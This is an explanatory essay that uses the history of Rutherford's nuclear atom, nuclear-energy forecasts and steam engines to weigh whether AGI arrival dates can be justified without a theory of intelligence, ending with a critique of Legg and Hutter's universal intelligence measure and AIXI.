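# Is there a theory of intelligence comparable to Rutherford's atom, and what does its absence mean for AI forecasts?

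## What Rutherford's model of the atom explained, and what it let physicists predict

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with roughly human breadth and level of ability, though researchers dispute the exact threshold. Many people and organisations publish forecasts of when it will arrive, called timelines, and the careful ones give a probability distribution over arrival dates. Some writers hold that all such dates are guesses, because nobody has yet done for intelligence what Ernest Rutherford did for the atom in 1911, when he gave physicists a simple model that they could test. The strength of this comparison depends on what the model enabled physicists to do. They had it for thirty-one years before anyone built a nuclear reactor, and in that time some of the best of them made forecasts about nuclear energy.

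A definition states what a term applies to. An operational definition does this with a test or measurement that decides each case. Before 1911, for example, chemists told elements apart by atomic weight, which they could determine without knowing what an atom contains. A theory, as the word is used here, is an account of what a thing consists of, from which anyone can derive numbers that may turn out wrong. A theory of intelligence would be such an account of whatever people, and perhaps machines, have when they are intelligent.

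### The scattering experiment of 1909

The leading model of the atom at the time came from J. J. Thomson, who had discovered the electron. He imagined a sphere of positive electricity, about 10⁻⁸ cm in radius, with the negative electrons circulating inside it. *The Centennial of the Atomic Nucleus* (Wróblewski, 2012) quotes a 1909 textbook on how the electrons would arrange themselves. Five settle into a single ring, a sixth has to go to the centre, and further rings form as the number grows. This pattern seemed to explain many of the facts of chemistry.

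Rutherford's laboratory in Manchester studied alpha particles, which are helium atoms without their electrons. Radioactive substances emit them at about 20,000 kilometres a second. Rutherford suggested that Ernest Marsden, a student whom his colleague Hans Geiger was training, look for alpha particles that a metal deflects through a large angle. *On a Diffuse Reflection of the α-Particles* (Geiger and Marsden, 1909) describes the experiment. Geiger and Marsden filled a glass tube with radon gas, sealed the end with a mica window thin enough to let alpha particles through, and set a metal plate about a centimetre away. They placed a screen of zinc sulphide, which gives off a tiny flash when an alpha particle strikes it, behind a piece of lead that blocked particles coming straight from the tube. The air accounted for about one flash a minute, so any others had to come from particles that the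 metal had sent back.

Through a microscope they counted 67 flashes a minute with a gold reflector, 27 with silver and 3.4 with aluminium. When they stacked gold foils, the count rose with the first layers, so the alpha particles were turning back inside the metal, not at its surface. Using a different source, whose output they could calculate, they found that platinum sent back about 1 particle in 8,000. Rutherford later compared the result to firing a fifteen-inch shell at tissue paper and having it bounce back.

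In Thomson's atom, the positive charge is spread evenly through a sphere, so its force is greatest at the surface, and even there it is far too weak to turn back anything as heavy and fast as an alpha particle. If the same charge is concentrated at a point, the force keeps rising with the inverse square of the distance as the particle approaches. Rutherford (1911), in *The Scattering of α and β Particles by Matter*, calculated that an alpha particle flying straight at a central charge 100 times that of the electron would stop about 3.4 × 10⁻¹² cm from it. This is some 3,000 times closer to the centre than the atom's edge is, so the force there is nearly nine million times the greatest force that Thomson's sphere could exert.

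The large deflections had to come from single encounters, because the small deflections a diffuse charge would produce were far too unlikely to add up to them. Most small deflections cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of encounters. Geiger had measured the ordinary spread of a beam behind thin gold foil and found that half the particles left it within about 2 degrees of their original direction. If that whole spread came from accumulated small deflections, the usual formula would put the chance of a 90-degree turn below one in 10⁶⁰⁰.

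### The nucleus and the scattering law

Rutherford therefore put one charge at the centre of the atom and spread an equal and opposite charge through the rest. Near the centre the spread-out charge hardly matters, and the alpha particle follows a hyperbola, as a comet does round the sun. Its deflection obeys

cot(φ/2) = 2p / b

where φ is the angle of deflection, p is the distance by which the particle's original line of flight would miss the centre, and b is the distance at which a head-on particle would stop. For a turn of 90 degrees p has to be half of b. That is about one six-thousandth of the atom's radius, and it explains why so few particles come back. A particle that would miss by ten times b turns through less than 6 degrees.

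The step from one particle to a whole beam is a matter of areas. Nobody can aim at a single atom, so the chance that a particle's line of flight passes between p and p + dp from some atom's centre is proportional to the area of a thin ring, 2πp dp. Rutherford replaced p by the angle that goes with it, divided by the area over which particles leaving at that angle spread out, and arrived at the number y that strike each unit area of a screen:

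y = Q n t b² / (16 r² sin⁴(φ/2))

Q is the number of particles in the beam, n the number of atoms in a unit volume of the foil, t the foil's thickness and r the distance to the screen, while b depends on the central charge and the particle's speed. The formula predicts that the count will vary as 1/sin⁴(φ/2), rise in proportion to the thickness of a thin foil and to the square of the central charge, and fall with the fourth power of the speed.

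Rutherford's formula predicts that nine times as many particles should arrive at 60 degrees as at 120. The number arriving at each angle is inversely proportional to the fourth power of the sine of half that angle. That fourth power is 1/16 for 60 degrees, since sin 30° is 1/2, and 9/16 for 120 degrees, since sin 60° is √3/2. Everything else in the formula cancels, so the ratio is the same for any metal, and choosing a different central charge can't change it.

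Geiger and Marsden (1913) tested the law by rotating a screen and microscope around the foil in a vacuum. They could count reliably only between about 5 and 90 flashes a minute, so they began with the large angles and moved to smaller ones over some weeks as the radioactive source decayed. They counted more than 100,000 flashes. For gold, the corrected counts were 477 at 60 degrees and 51.9 at 120, a ratio of 9.2. For silver, the ratio was 9.7. The table compares some of their counts with the law's predictions, with the count at 120 degrees taken as 1.

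| Angle | Law | Gold | Silver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150° | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 120° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 9.0 | 9.2 | 9.7 |
| 30° | 125 | 150 | 159 |
| 15° | 1,938 | 2,543 | 3,194 |

The fit is worse at small angles, where silver scattered about two-thirds more particles than the law predicts when scaled to match the count at 120 degrees. Geiger and Marsden noticed that the deviations were systematic and suspected a slight asymmetry in the apparatus. They considered them small, given that the particle count varied by a factor of 250,000 over the range of angles they measured. That seems fair, since the rival theory, which treated large deflections as the sum of many small ones, was wrong at large angles by hundreds of powers of ten.

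Agreement about the central charge came more slowly. Rutherford calculated values of 97 and 114 electron charges for gold from Geiger's measurements. He got 138 for platinum, whose charge should be almost the same, from measurements with beta particles (fast electrons) by J. A. Crowther, who had taken his own results as support for Thomson. The modern figures are 79 for gold and 78 for platinum. At the end of 1913, Henry Moseley, who had begun the work in Manchester, showed from the X-rays of many elements that each step along the periodic table adds one unit of nuclear charge. After that, two laboratories with different instruments could expect to assign gold the same number.

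### What the model left out

By the standards of its day, Rutherford's proposal was hardly a model of the atom. Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, points out that Rutherford offered it chiefly as a theory of scattering. He did not say how the electrons were arranged, which physicists then expected of an atomic model, so he could not explain chemical bonds, the periodic table or the particular colours of light that each element emits. He left open whether the central charge was positive or negative. He also set aside the question of why such an atom would hold together, although by the physics of the time an electron circling a nucleus would radiate away its energy and spiral in. Few people took notice, and Rutherford himself mentioned the nuclear atom only twice in his 1913 textbook, which ran to some 700 pages.

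Niels Bohr, who came to Manchester in 1912, supplied much of what Rutherford's model lacked. He postulated that an electron can occupy only certain orbits, in which it does not radiate, and that it emits light of a definite frequency when it drops from one orbit to another. From these assumptions he calculated the spectrum of hydrogen, and by 1916 physicists generally accepted the nuclear atom.

Physicists took much longer to understand the inside of the nucleus. Until about 1933, most thought it consisted of protons and electrons. In a 1920 lecture, Rutherford proposed a neutral particle made of a proton and an electron bound tightly together, and said it should enter atoms easily because it had no charge to repel it. James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932. Nothing in the 1911 model suggested fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two large pieces.

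### Criteria for a comparable theory of intelligence

Judging by this history, a theory of intelligence comparable to the nuclear atom should identify what intelligence consists of, as Rutherford identified a tiny charged centre and a diffuse charge around it. It should also supply a quantity that rival researchers measure in the same way, as physicists came to do with nuclear charge, and make numerical predictions that could prove wrong, as the factor of nine could have in 1913.

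A theory of intelligence could meet these three requirements and still be incomplete, since Rutherford's model left out most of what chemists wanted to know about atoms. His model did not meet all three when he published it, because physicists did not agree on the nuclear charge of each element until Moseley's work. The requirement about composition is the most debatable, because a science can make good predictions about a thing without knowing what it is made of. Engineers could calculate the greatest possible efficiency of a steam engine from two temperatures decades before physicists agreed that atoms exist. But Rutherford did explain what atoms are made of, so anyone who asks for a comparable theory of intelligence is asking for an account of what intelligence is made of.

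### How forecasts of nuclear energy fared

Physicists knew that atoms hold a great deal of energy before they knew that atoms have nuclei. In 1903 Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy put the output of a gram of radium at no less than 15,000 calories a year. They wrote that all atoms contain "atomic energy" and thought it might keep the sun burning, but they could not say whether anyone would ever be able to release it deliberately.

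Thirty years later, on 11 September 1933, Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was "talking moonshine", according to a Times report reproduced by Today in Science History. Newspapers reported his words differently, and one version limits the remark to the means and knowledge of the day. On either wording he had a good argument, which followed from his own model. Experimenters at the time broke nuclei by firing charged particles at them. A nucleus is a very small target and repels anything with a positive charge, so nearly all the projectiles lose their energy without breaking one. When Patrick Blackett photographed about 420,000 tracks of alpha particles in 1925, he found eight in which one had transformed a nitrogen nucleus. Backreaction (2011), a physics blog, compares the prospect of getting power that way to running an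 engine on antimatter from a particle accelerator. Edward Teller, later a designer of the hydrogen bomb, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that he had heard Rutherford talk for twenty minutes or more almost entirely about how hard it is to bring two nuclei together.

The argument does not apply to neutrons, which carry no charge. Rutherford himself had made this point in 1920, and Chadwick had discovered the neutron a year before the Leicester speech.

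Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction that same September. If an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, each of the two could set off another reaction, and the process would multiply by itself. The traditional date for the idea is 12 September, the morning after the speech. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who went through Szilard's 1934 patent on his blog Restricted Data, notes that the exact timing is in dispute. He gives more attention to the fact that Szilard knew of no element that behaved in the way he needed. One scheme in the patent passes pairs of bound neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium. Another has beryllium release two neutrons for each one it absorbs, which consumes energy instead of producing it. Szilard mentioned uranium and thorium in a passage of March 1934 that he later withdrew, but he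 did not expect them to split. Wellerstein concludes that a reader in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed the idea.

In the autumn of 1933, one physicist had reached the wrong conclusion by a sound argument, while another had the right idea but no material to carry it out. Both knew the nuclear model of the atom, but it could not settle the matter, because the answer depended on whether a particular kind of nucleus would break up and release more neutrons when struck by a neutron. Nobody could calculate that from the theory of the time, or at first recognise it in the laboratory. The Nuclear Museum's *1895 to 1937* records that Enrico Fermi's team in Rome split uranium with neutrons in May 1934 without realising it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the evidence in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists elsewhere heard of it within weeks.

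Even then a chain reaction was no more than a possibility. Physicists now describe it using the multiplication factor k, the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away, and if it is above 1, the reaction grows. In January 1939 nobody knew whether k for uranium would be above or below 1. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Chronology For The Origin Of Atomic Weapons* lists the main unknowns: how many neutrons a fission releases, and how readily the different isotopes of uranium absorb neutrons or split when neutrons of various speeds strike them. Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and, when a colleague pressed him for a figure, said 10 percent. The anecdote appears in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an essay on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superhuman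 AI. Because k had not been measured, Fermi's 10 percent looks more like an ordinary expert's guess than the failure of imagination the essay takes it to be. He at least gave the right kind of answer by stating a probability rather than a date.

In the spring of 1939 teams in Paris and New York found that each fission releases more than one neutron on average. Over the next two years physicists measured how often uranium and the materials around it capture neutrons, and forecasts began to include dates. In July 1941 Britain's MAUD committee judged in its report that a bomb was feasible and could be ready in about two years. According to the Department of Energy's *Making of the Met Lab*, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, passed this on to President Roosevelt that October but warned that it was not a proved case. The first test was on 16 July 1945, four years after the report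 and about twice as long as the committee had estimated. Around the start of 1942 Arthur Compton, who led the work on chain reactions, drew up a schedule with a working reactor by January 1943 and a bomb by January 1945. The reactor was working a month early, and the bomb was ready about half a year late.

Those are good forecasts, though Compton's was also a plan, and he had government money to carry it out. Unlike the talk of 1933, they drew on a handful of measurements of one element, all made after December 1938. Without the nuclear atom, physicists would not have known what to measure. But they had already had that theory for twenty-seven years, and no one could have used it alone to predict when a reactor would be built, even though it had met every criterion above by the end of 1913.

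By the end of 1942 Fermi could forecast the course of a chain reaction to the minute. On 16 November his team at the University of Chicago began stacking uranium and 45,000 graphite blocks in a rackets court. On 2 December he ordered a control rod pulled out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radioactivity would keep climbing instead of levelling off. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, from the same website as the essay on Szilard, gives k at that moment as 1.0006, which means each generation had 1.0006 times as many neutrons as the last and the number doubled in about 1,155 generations. The count doubled every two minutes, so each generation took about a tenth of a second. That is slow for neutrons, because a small share of them leave the split nuclei only after a delay. Fermi knew about the delay, and knew that if k were about 0.65 percent higher, the reaction would no longer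 depend on the delayed neutrons and would run away. He let the neutron count double fourteen times, to about 16,000 times its starting level, and then shut the pile down.

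## The argument that arrival dates are guesses without a theory of intelligence

Fermi could predict what his pile would do next because he had measured k and understood what it meant. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about AGI* (2024), argues that researchers lack a "coherent theoretical model" of general intelligence. They cannot explain why people have more of it than dogs, or how people and dogs differ from crows and octopuses. They also don't know why large language models (LLMs), programs that learn to write by predicting the next word of a text, work as well as they do, or how much better they can get. Some experts think AGI is perhaps close and others think it probably isn't, but Evans regards both views as intuitions.

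Evans does not conclude that AGI is far off. He thinks LLMs seem to be getting close, and when he asks whether they will get there, he answers "Maybe, yes!" In the Farnam Street podcast interview *Benedict Evans*, he calls himself a centrist who thinks AI is the biggest thing since the iPhone, but no bigger than that.

Evans prefers to compare AI with the Apollo programme. The engineers who sent people to the Moon had a theory of gravity and a theory of rockets. They could calculate the pressure in a combustion chamber, the effect of making a rocket 25 percent bigger, and whether a given weight of fuel would get it there. The sum for the fuel takes one line. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed v and the rocket has to gain a total speed Δv, then its weight at launch, m₀, and its weight with the fuel gone, m₁, must satisfy

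m₀ / m₁ = e^(Δv / v)

To reach the Moon, a rocket must gain about 12 kilometres a second of speed. A good engine expels its exhaust at about 4 kilometres a second, so the rocket must weigh about 20 times (e³) as much full as empty. If it weighed only 10 times as much, it would gain 9.2 kilometres a second, roughly enough to orbit the Earth, and the designer would know it was about 2.8 short. Evans remarks that Isaac Newton could have done the arithmetic for Apollo's Saturn rocket.

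He sees no equivalent for LLMs. This goes slightly too far, because developers can use formulas called scaling laws to estimate how much better a larger model will be at predicting text. But nobody can tell from a given improvement in predicting text how far a model is from general intelligence.

In a Financial Times column that April, which the department-store association IADS summarised in *Is AGI a tangible objective?* (2024), Evans made the same point about nuclear energy: physicists had a theory of fission, and nobody has one of AGI. Rutherford's atom itself turns up in an anonymous reader's comment on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of LLMs. In 1930, the reader writes, physicists had the nuclear model of the atom, so the science of fission was there and only the engineering remained. AGI, by contrast, rests on an assumption about how computers relate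 to minds. (An article in UnHerd also draws on Rutherford in discussing AI, but to show that eminent experts can disagree.)

The reader has the history wrong. In 1930 nobody had discovered the neutron or fission, and in 1933 Rutherford used the nuclear model to argue against atomic power. Evans's argument is easier to defend, because physicists did work out a theory of fission in 1939. But the MAUD committee and Compton also needed measurements of uranium before they could estimate when a bomb could be ready.

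In *Without a theory of intelligence*, published on his blog The Technium in August 2026, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, is more specific about what is missing. He asks what the smallest thing is that can produce intelligence, and whether human and machine intelligence share an ingredient. He also asks whether intelligence has one dimension or many, how to measure it, and what formula would give more of it. Nobody knows how much energy it needs. The brain runs on about 25 watts, so he suspects that today's giant data centres may be a passing phase. Nobody can tell whether current LLMs achieve 1 percent or 90 percent of what is physically possible on their chips. Kelly hopes for a theory that would give the energy and bits of data needed for each unit of learning, and the limits on both.

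The venture capital firm Pebblebed argues on its blog that "intelligence" is not a technical term, and that mathematics and computer science have no concept of it that people could use to prove theorems about it or test a system for it. Some mathematicians would disagree, since they have published formal definitions of intelligence for those purposes.

### The argument in three steps

Evans does not set out his premises one by one, and Kelly is writing about the design of AI, not about when AGI will arrive. Put together, though, their points make an argument about dates:

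1. No theory of intelligence exists.
2. Without a theory of intelligence, nobody can know how far current AI is from AGI.
3. Without knowing how far current AI is from AGI, nobody can justify a date for its arrival.

If all three are true, every date on offer is a guess.

Even if none of the candidates for a theory of intelligence qualifies, the distance to AGI may still be knowable, as Evans's own example shows. The Apollo engineers didn't need a theory of gravity to know how far away the Moon was. In the second century AD, the astronomer Ptolemy used the Moon's apparent shift against the stars to estimate its average distance at new and full moon as 59 times the Earth's radius. The modern average is about 60. Ptolemy needed geometry and a unit of length for his estimate, which he made some 1,500 years before Newton published his theory of gravity.

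A forecaster of AGI likewise needs a scale that applies to both people and machines. Evans says there isn't one, so we can't plot people and ChatGPT on a chart and draw a line to show when one will reach the other. Researchers have since drawn roughly this kind of chart, using the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. People dispute whether such charts measure general intelligence or something narrower. That is a serious objection, but researchers can test a scale without a theory of intelligence.

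Kelly allows that there may be no theory to find, because intelligence could turn out to be a messy phenomenon, like life, that fits no formula. If so, the argument would mean that no arrival date could ever be justified. A machine might one day do 99 out of every 100 jobs as well as people, having done 98 the year before. The argument implies that a forecaster who then expected it to do the last job as well as people within a few years would be guessing just as much as someone who had made the same forecast in 1950, which is hard to accept.

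People have also predicted dates correctly without understanding what they were predicting. Babylonian astronomers noticed that eclipses recur after 223 lunar months, about 18 years, and used this cycle to predict them without a theory of how the Moon moves. So Kelly overstates his case when he writes that without a theory we can never predict what AI will do. But the Babylonians had centuries of eclipses to learn from. The third premise is more plausible for events like the arrival of AGI, which have never happened before and so have left no record to learn from.

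The usual substitute for a record is to survey experts, and Evans doubts that this helps. A representative poll of theologians, he says, would not settle the nature of God. He also compares such surveys to the bundling of risky mortgages into bonds that were supposed to be safe. Whether the comparison holds depends on how far the experts share their mistakes. Suppose that each of 100 experts is typically wrong by 20 years. If their errors are unrelated, most of them cancel, and the average is typically wrong by 20/√100, or 2 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the experts have read the same papers or share a false assumption, the typical error of the average is

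20 × √(0.5 + 0.5/100) ≈ 14.2 years

Asking a million more experts would barely help, because the error they share never cancels. The figure cannot fall below 20 × √0.5, or about 14.14 years. The mortgage bonds failed for the same reason, when house prices fell across the country and borrowers defaulted together.

To show that experts have been wrong before, Evans cites the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who supposedly said in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky later said he had been misquoted. Evans admits that old mistakes don't prove the current forecasts wrong, but he argues that leading scientists can all be wrong at the same time, and that nobody can calculate how correlated their errors about AGI are until it arrives.

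### Steam engines before thermodynamics, batteries before Maxwell

Some people go further than Evans and treat the missing science as a reason to expect a long wait. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues in part that AGI seems to need deep scientific discoveries, which could easily take many decades.

Engineers have often built things first and understood them later. In a conversation published by the Poggio Lab at MIT, the interviewer says the lab's head, Tomaso Poggio, thinks AI is now where electricity was between Volta and Maxwell. The interviewer's guest, Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas, compares today's AI to the steam engine before Ludwig Boltzmann explained heat by the motion of atoms in the 1870s.

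A technology can arrive before anyone has a theory of how it works. Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water out of a coal mine in 1712, and in 1769 James Watt patented a separate condenser that cut the engine's use of coal by more than half. The French engineer Sadi Carnot didn't publish the first real theory of heat engines until 1824, when steam was already driving mills and boats. Anyone who argued in 1711 that a useful steam engine must be far off, because nobody understood heat, would have been wrong within a year. Similarly, Alessandro Volta announced his battery in 1800, and telegraph wires already crossed North America when James Clerk Maxwell published his equations for electricity and magnetism in 1865.

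But these examples are successes, which are easier to remember than failures. Alchemists also worked without a theory of what they were doing, and in more than a thousand years they never made gold from lead. Nobody could have predicted from the lack of a theory which of these projects would succeed.

Carnot's work shows what a theory can add once the machine exists. He wanted to know whether there is a limit to the work an engine can get from a given amount of heat. An engine does work only while heat passes from something hot to something cold, much as a water wheel does work only while water falls. Carnot imagined an ideal engine that could also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. Suppose another engine got more work from the same heat. It could drive the ideal engine backwards, returning all the heat to the hot body, and still have work left over.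 Carnot took that to be impossible. So no engine can do better than the reversible one, whatever fluid it uses, and the limit depends only on the two temperatures.

Carnot still believed that heat was an indestructible fluid, and around 1850 Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson, the later Lord Kelvin, had to repair his proof. In its modern form, the largest share of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

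η = 1 − T(cold) / T(hot)

with both temperatures counted from absolute zero. Watt used steam at a little over 100 °C. If the condenser is at 40 °C, the limit is 1 − 313/373, or 16 percent. Watt's engines turned roughly 3 percent of the heat of their coal into work, so they had reached about a fifth of what was possible at those temperatures. This is the kind of answer that Kelly wants for LLMs. An engineer can also see from the formula what to work on next. Steam at 160 °C raises the limit to 28 percent, while replacing water with alcohol, which some inventors had tried, does nothing for it.

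Kelly believes that the lack of such a theory held back the steam engine for decades, but the engineers at the Cornish mines did fairly well without one. They were using high-pressure steam before Carnot published, and from 1811 they issued monthly figures for how much water each engine lifted on a bushel of coal. The average roughly tripled in thirty years. A mine owner could have used these reports to forecast the next year's figure fairly well, but not to work out how much more the engines could improve.

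Telegraph engineers had more trouble when they built cables far longer than any they had tried. A sharp electrical pulse spreads out as it travels along an undersea cable, and Thomson calculated in the 1850s that the delay grows with the square of the length, so a 2,000-mile cable would have 400 times the delay of a similar 100-mile one. Wildman Whitehouse, the electrician for the company planning an Atlantic cable, did not believe him. When the company got a cable working in 1858, Queen Victoria's 98-word greeting took 16 hours to send. Whitehouse tried to force the signals through with high voltages, which helped to ruin the cable within weeks. The company had hoped to open the line in 1857, but the first lasting cable was not ready until 1866. Snapped cables and the American Civil War account for much of that delay, so the company could not have predicted the right date from Thomson's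 law, but it could have learned that success over short distances proved little about the Atlantic.

### Whether the claim about dates survives

Evans anticipates the steam-engine reply. He acknowledges that some people think AI is at an empirical stage, like physics after Galileo's experiments but before Newton explained them. He answers that we can watch the rocket go up without knowing how far away the Moon is. This answer is good, though limited. Newcomen could build an engine without a theory of heat, but nobody in 1712 could have used it to predict that a public railway would carry passengers by steam in 1825.

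Agüera y Arcas gives a more recent example in his interview with the Poggio Lab. He believes LLMs already have general intelligence, though he admits that most specialists disagree. In 2015 his team at Google was working on next-word prediction for phone keyboards, and he says neither he nor anyone he knew expected the method to lead to general intelligence. He changed his mind in 2021 after conversations with LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. If he is right about LLMs, people built general intelligence without a theory of it, and some of those closest to the work did not expect it.

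But a theory would not have been enough to supply the date, because a forecaster needs to know the speed of progress as well as the distance left. Newton published his theory of gravity in 1687, when astronomers already knew the distance to the Moon, and people landed there 282 years later. When President Kennedy promised in 1961 that there would be a landing by the end of the decade, a rocket had just carried a man into orbit, and his advisers had some idea of how fast rockets were improving and how much money Congress would provide.

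Evans is right that nobody can currently derive a date for AGI from an understanding of intelligence. But a date need not be a guess, because a forecaster might measure both the distance to AGI and the speed of progress on some agreed scale, as the Cornish engineers did with water and coal. A forecaster of AGI also has an advantage over Kelly, who wants to know the physical limits of machines, because the target is roughly human ability and there are many humans to measure.

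Watt had a similar problem when selling engines to mill owners who used horses. By the usual account, he found that a mill horse pulled with a force of 180 pounds while walking a circle of 12 feet radius 2.4 times a minute. That comes to 2.4 × 2π × 12 × 180, or about 32,600 foot-pounds a minute, which he rounded up to 33,000 and called one horsepower. An owner could then work out how many horses an engine would replace, although neither he nor Watt had a theory of heat or of muscles. This worked because the mill needed only pulling power from the horse. Farm horses also had to turn at the end of a furrow, cross soft ground and stop when told to, and tractors did not replace most of them until well into the twentieth century. A farmer in the 1780s could not have predicted that from Watt's measurement.

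## Mathematical definitions of intelligence

Watt could sell engines by the horsepower because he had settled what to measure and in what unit. Some computer scientists believe they have at least settled what to measure for intelligence. If they are right, a theory of intelligence exists, contrary to what Evans and Kelly say.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists some seventy definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Minsky defined intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure, and another psychologist called it "the capacity to acquire capacity".

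The definitions repeatedly describe intelligence as belonging to an agent dealing with its surroundings, involving success at some goal, and depending on adapting to different goals and surroundings. Legg and Hutter combined these features in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They left out learning and understanding because an agent needs both to succeed in so many environments. Some of the seventy definitions don't fit, such as one psychologist's list of sensation, memory, imagination and other faculties. The sentence is therefore more a choice among the definitions than an average of them, and Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to call any definition objectively correct.

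### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter's longer paper, *Universal Intelligence* (2007), turned the sentence into a formula. The environment sends an agent an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the environment tosses two coins, and the agent earns a dollar for guessing how many land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one, which is right half the time. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, guessing two is right 81 percent of the time, and an intelligent agent would notice this after some rounds and switch.

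V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward can't exceed 1, so V can't exceed 1 either. They also require that a computer could calculate the environment's probabilities, which still allows for coin tosses and is consistent with all known physics.

Infinitely many environments qualify, so a plain average is impossible and some have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones. They write K(μ) for the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has a low complexity, because a short loop can print it, while a typical string of a trillion random digits has no program much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, and the agent's universal intelligence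 is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over every environment μ that qualifies.

Legg and Hutter base these weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers for k = 1 to 4, then 58 for k = 5. The answer 58 would be marked wrong on an IQ test, although the first four numbers don't rule it out. Legg and Hutter want agents that bet on the simpler pattern to do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

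The measure ranks very simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. One that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards does better, and one that also remembers the previous step does better still. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below the agent with the table, because it can only play chess and the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe. If the shortest such program had 1,000 bits, perfect chess would add at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹, to Deep Blue's score.

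The same arithmetic applies to the work of an accountant or a surgeon, which surely takes more than 1,000 bits to describe. So with any ordinary programming language, skill at a particular human job adds almost nothing to Υ, and nearly all of an agent's score comes from environments that have no practical use.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the best possible agent, AIXI, in 2000. AIXI starts by giving each computable environment it could be in a probability in line with that environment's weight. After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that made the observation likely. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward over the whole future, averaged across all these environments.

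No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. With perhaps a few hundred more bits, a programmer could make it go through all possible strings in order and print the first one whose complexity is over a million bits. The resulting program would be little more than 10,000 bits long, but by definition no program under a million bits can print that string, so no program can calculate K. Even if one could, AIXI's planning would take far too much computation. With two possible actions and two possible observations at each step, the next 100 steps can go in 4¹⁰⁰ ways, or about 10⁶⁰.

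Legg and Hutter don't regard this as a flaw. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern, and in practice people run a list of statistical tests. If the tests were the definition, a patterned sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random. This is a convincing defence of their definition, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to calculate a number. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the measure is not straightforward.

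A related definition did produce a test. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo replaced K with a measure of complexity that a computer can calculate and that also takes a program's running time into account. His C-Test asks for the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m, and the complexity is 9) or a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g, and the complexity is 12). People who took it got plausible scores. Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition that had led to a usable test, but they object that it covers only prediction, while an agent in the world also has to act.

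### How the score depends on the reference machine

The length of a program depends on its programming language. In place of a language, the theory uses a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many reference machines to choose from, and an environment that takes 2 bits to describe on one may take 3 on another.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits on some reference machine, and two agents earn the following rewards in them.

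| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Second | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Agent A scores 0.9/4 + 0.2/8 + 0.2/32, or 0.256. Agent B scores 0.241, so A counts as more intelligent, although B does better in two of the three environments. On another reference machine, the first environment might take 3 bits and the second 2. A's score would then drop to 0.169 and B's would rise to 0.303, so B would count as more intelligent even though neither agent had changed.

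The choice of reference machine matters little for most purposes, but it can matter a great deal for Υ. Any reference machine can imitate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant. If the translation takes 100 bits, a complexity of a million bits changes by at most 0.01 percent. In Υ, however, K is in the exponent, so a change of 100 bits can multiply a weight by 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Switching machines can therefore reverse a ranking, as a single bit did in the example, whereas converting heights from metres to feet never changes which of two people is taller.

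If one agent did better than another in every environment, it would never score lower, whatever the weights. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that no agent does better than another in every environment when the measure covers all computable environments. For any two agents that would at some point act differently, there is a computable environment that gives full reward forever to an agent that takes the first agent's action when they first diverge, and nothing to one that takes the second's. Another environment does the opposite.

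Leike and Hutter also found that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI itself perform badly. For any fixed policy that a computer could follow, however foolish, there is an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to the policy. If the agent departs from it, the agent enters a state they call hell, where it never receives reward again. On a suitably chosen reference machine, this environment has such a short program that AIXI initially assigns a 99 percent probability to being in it.

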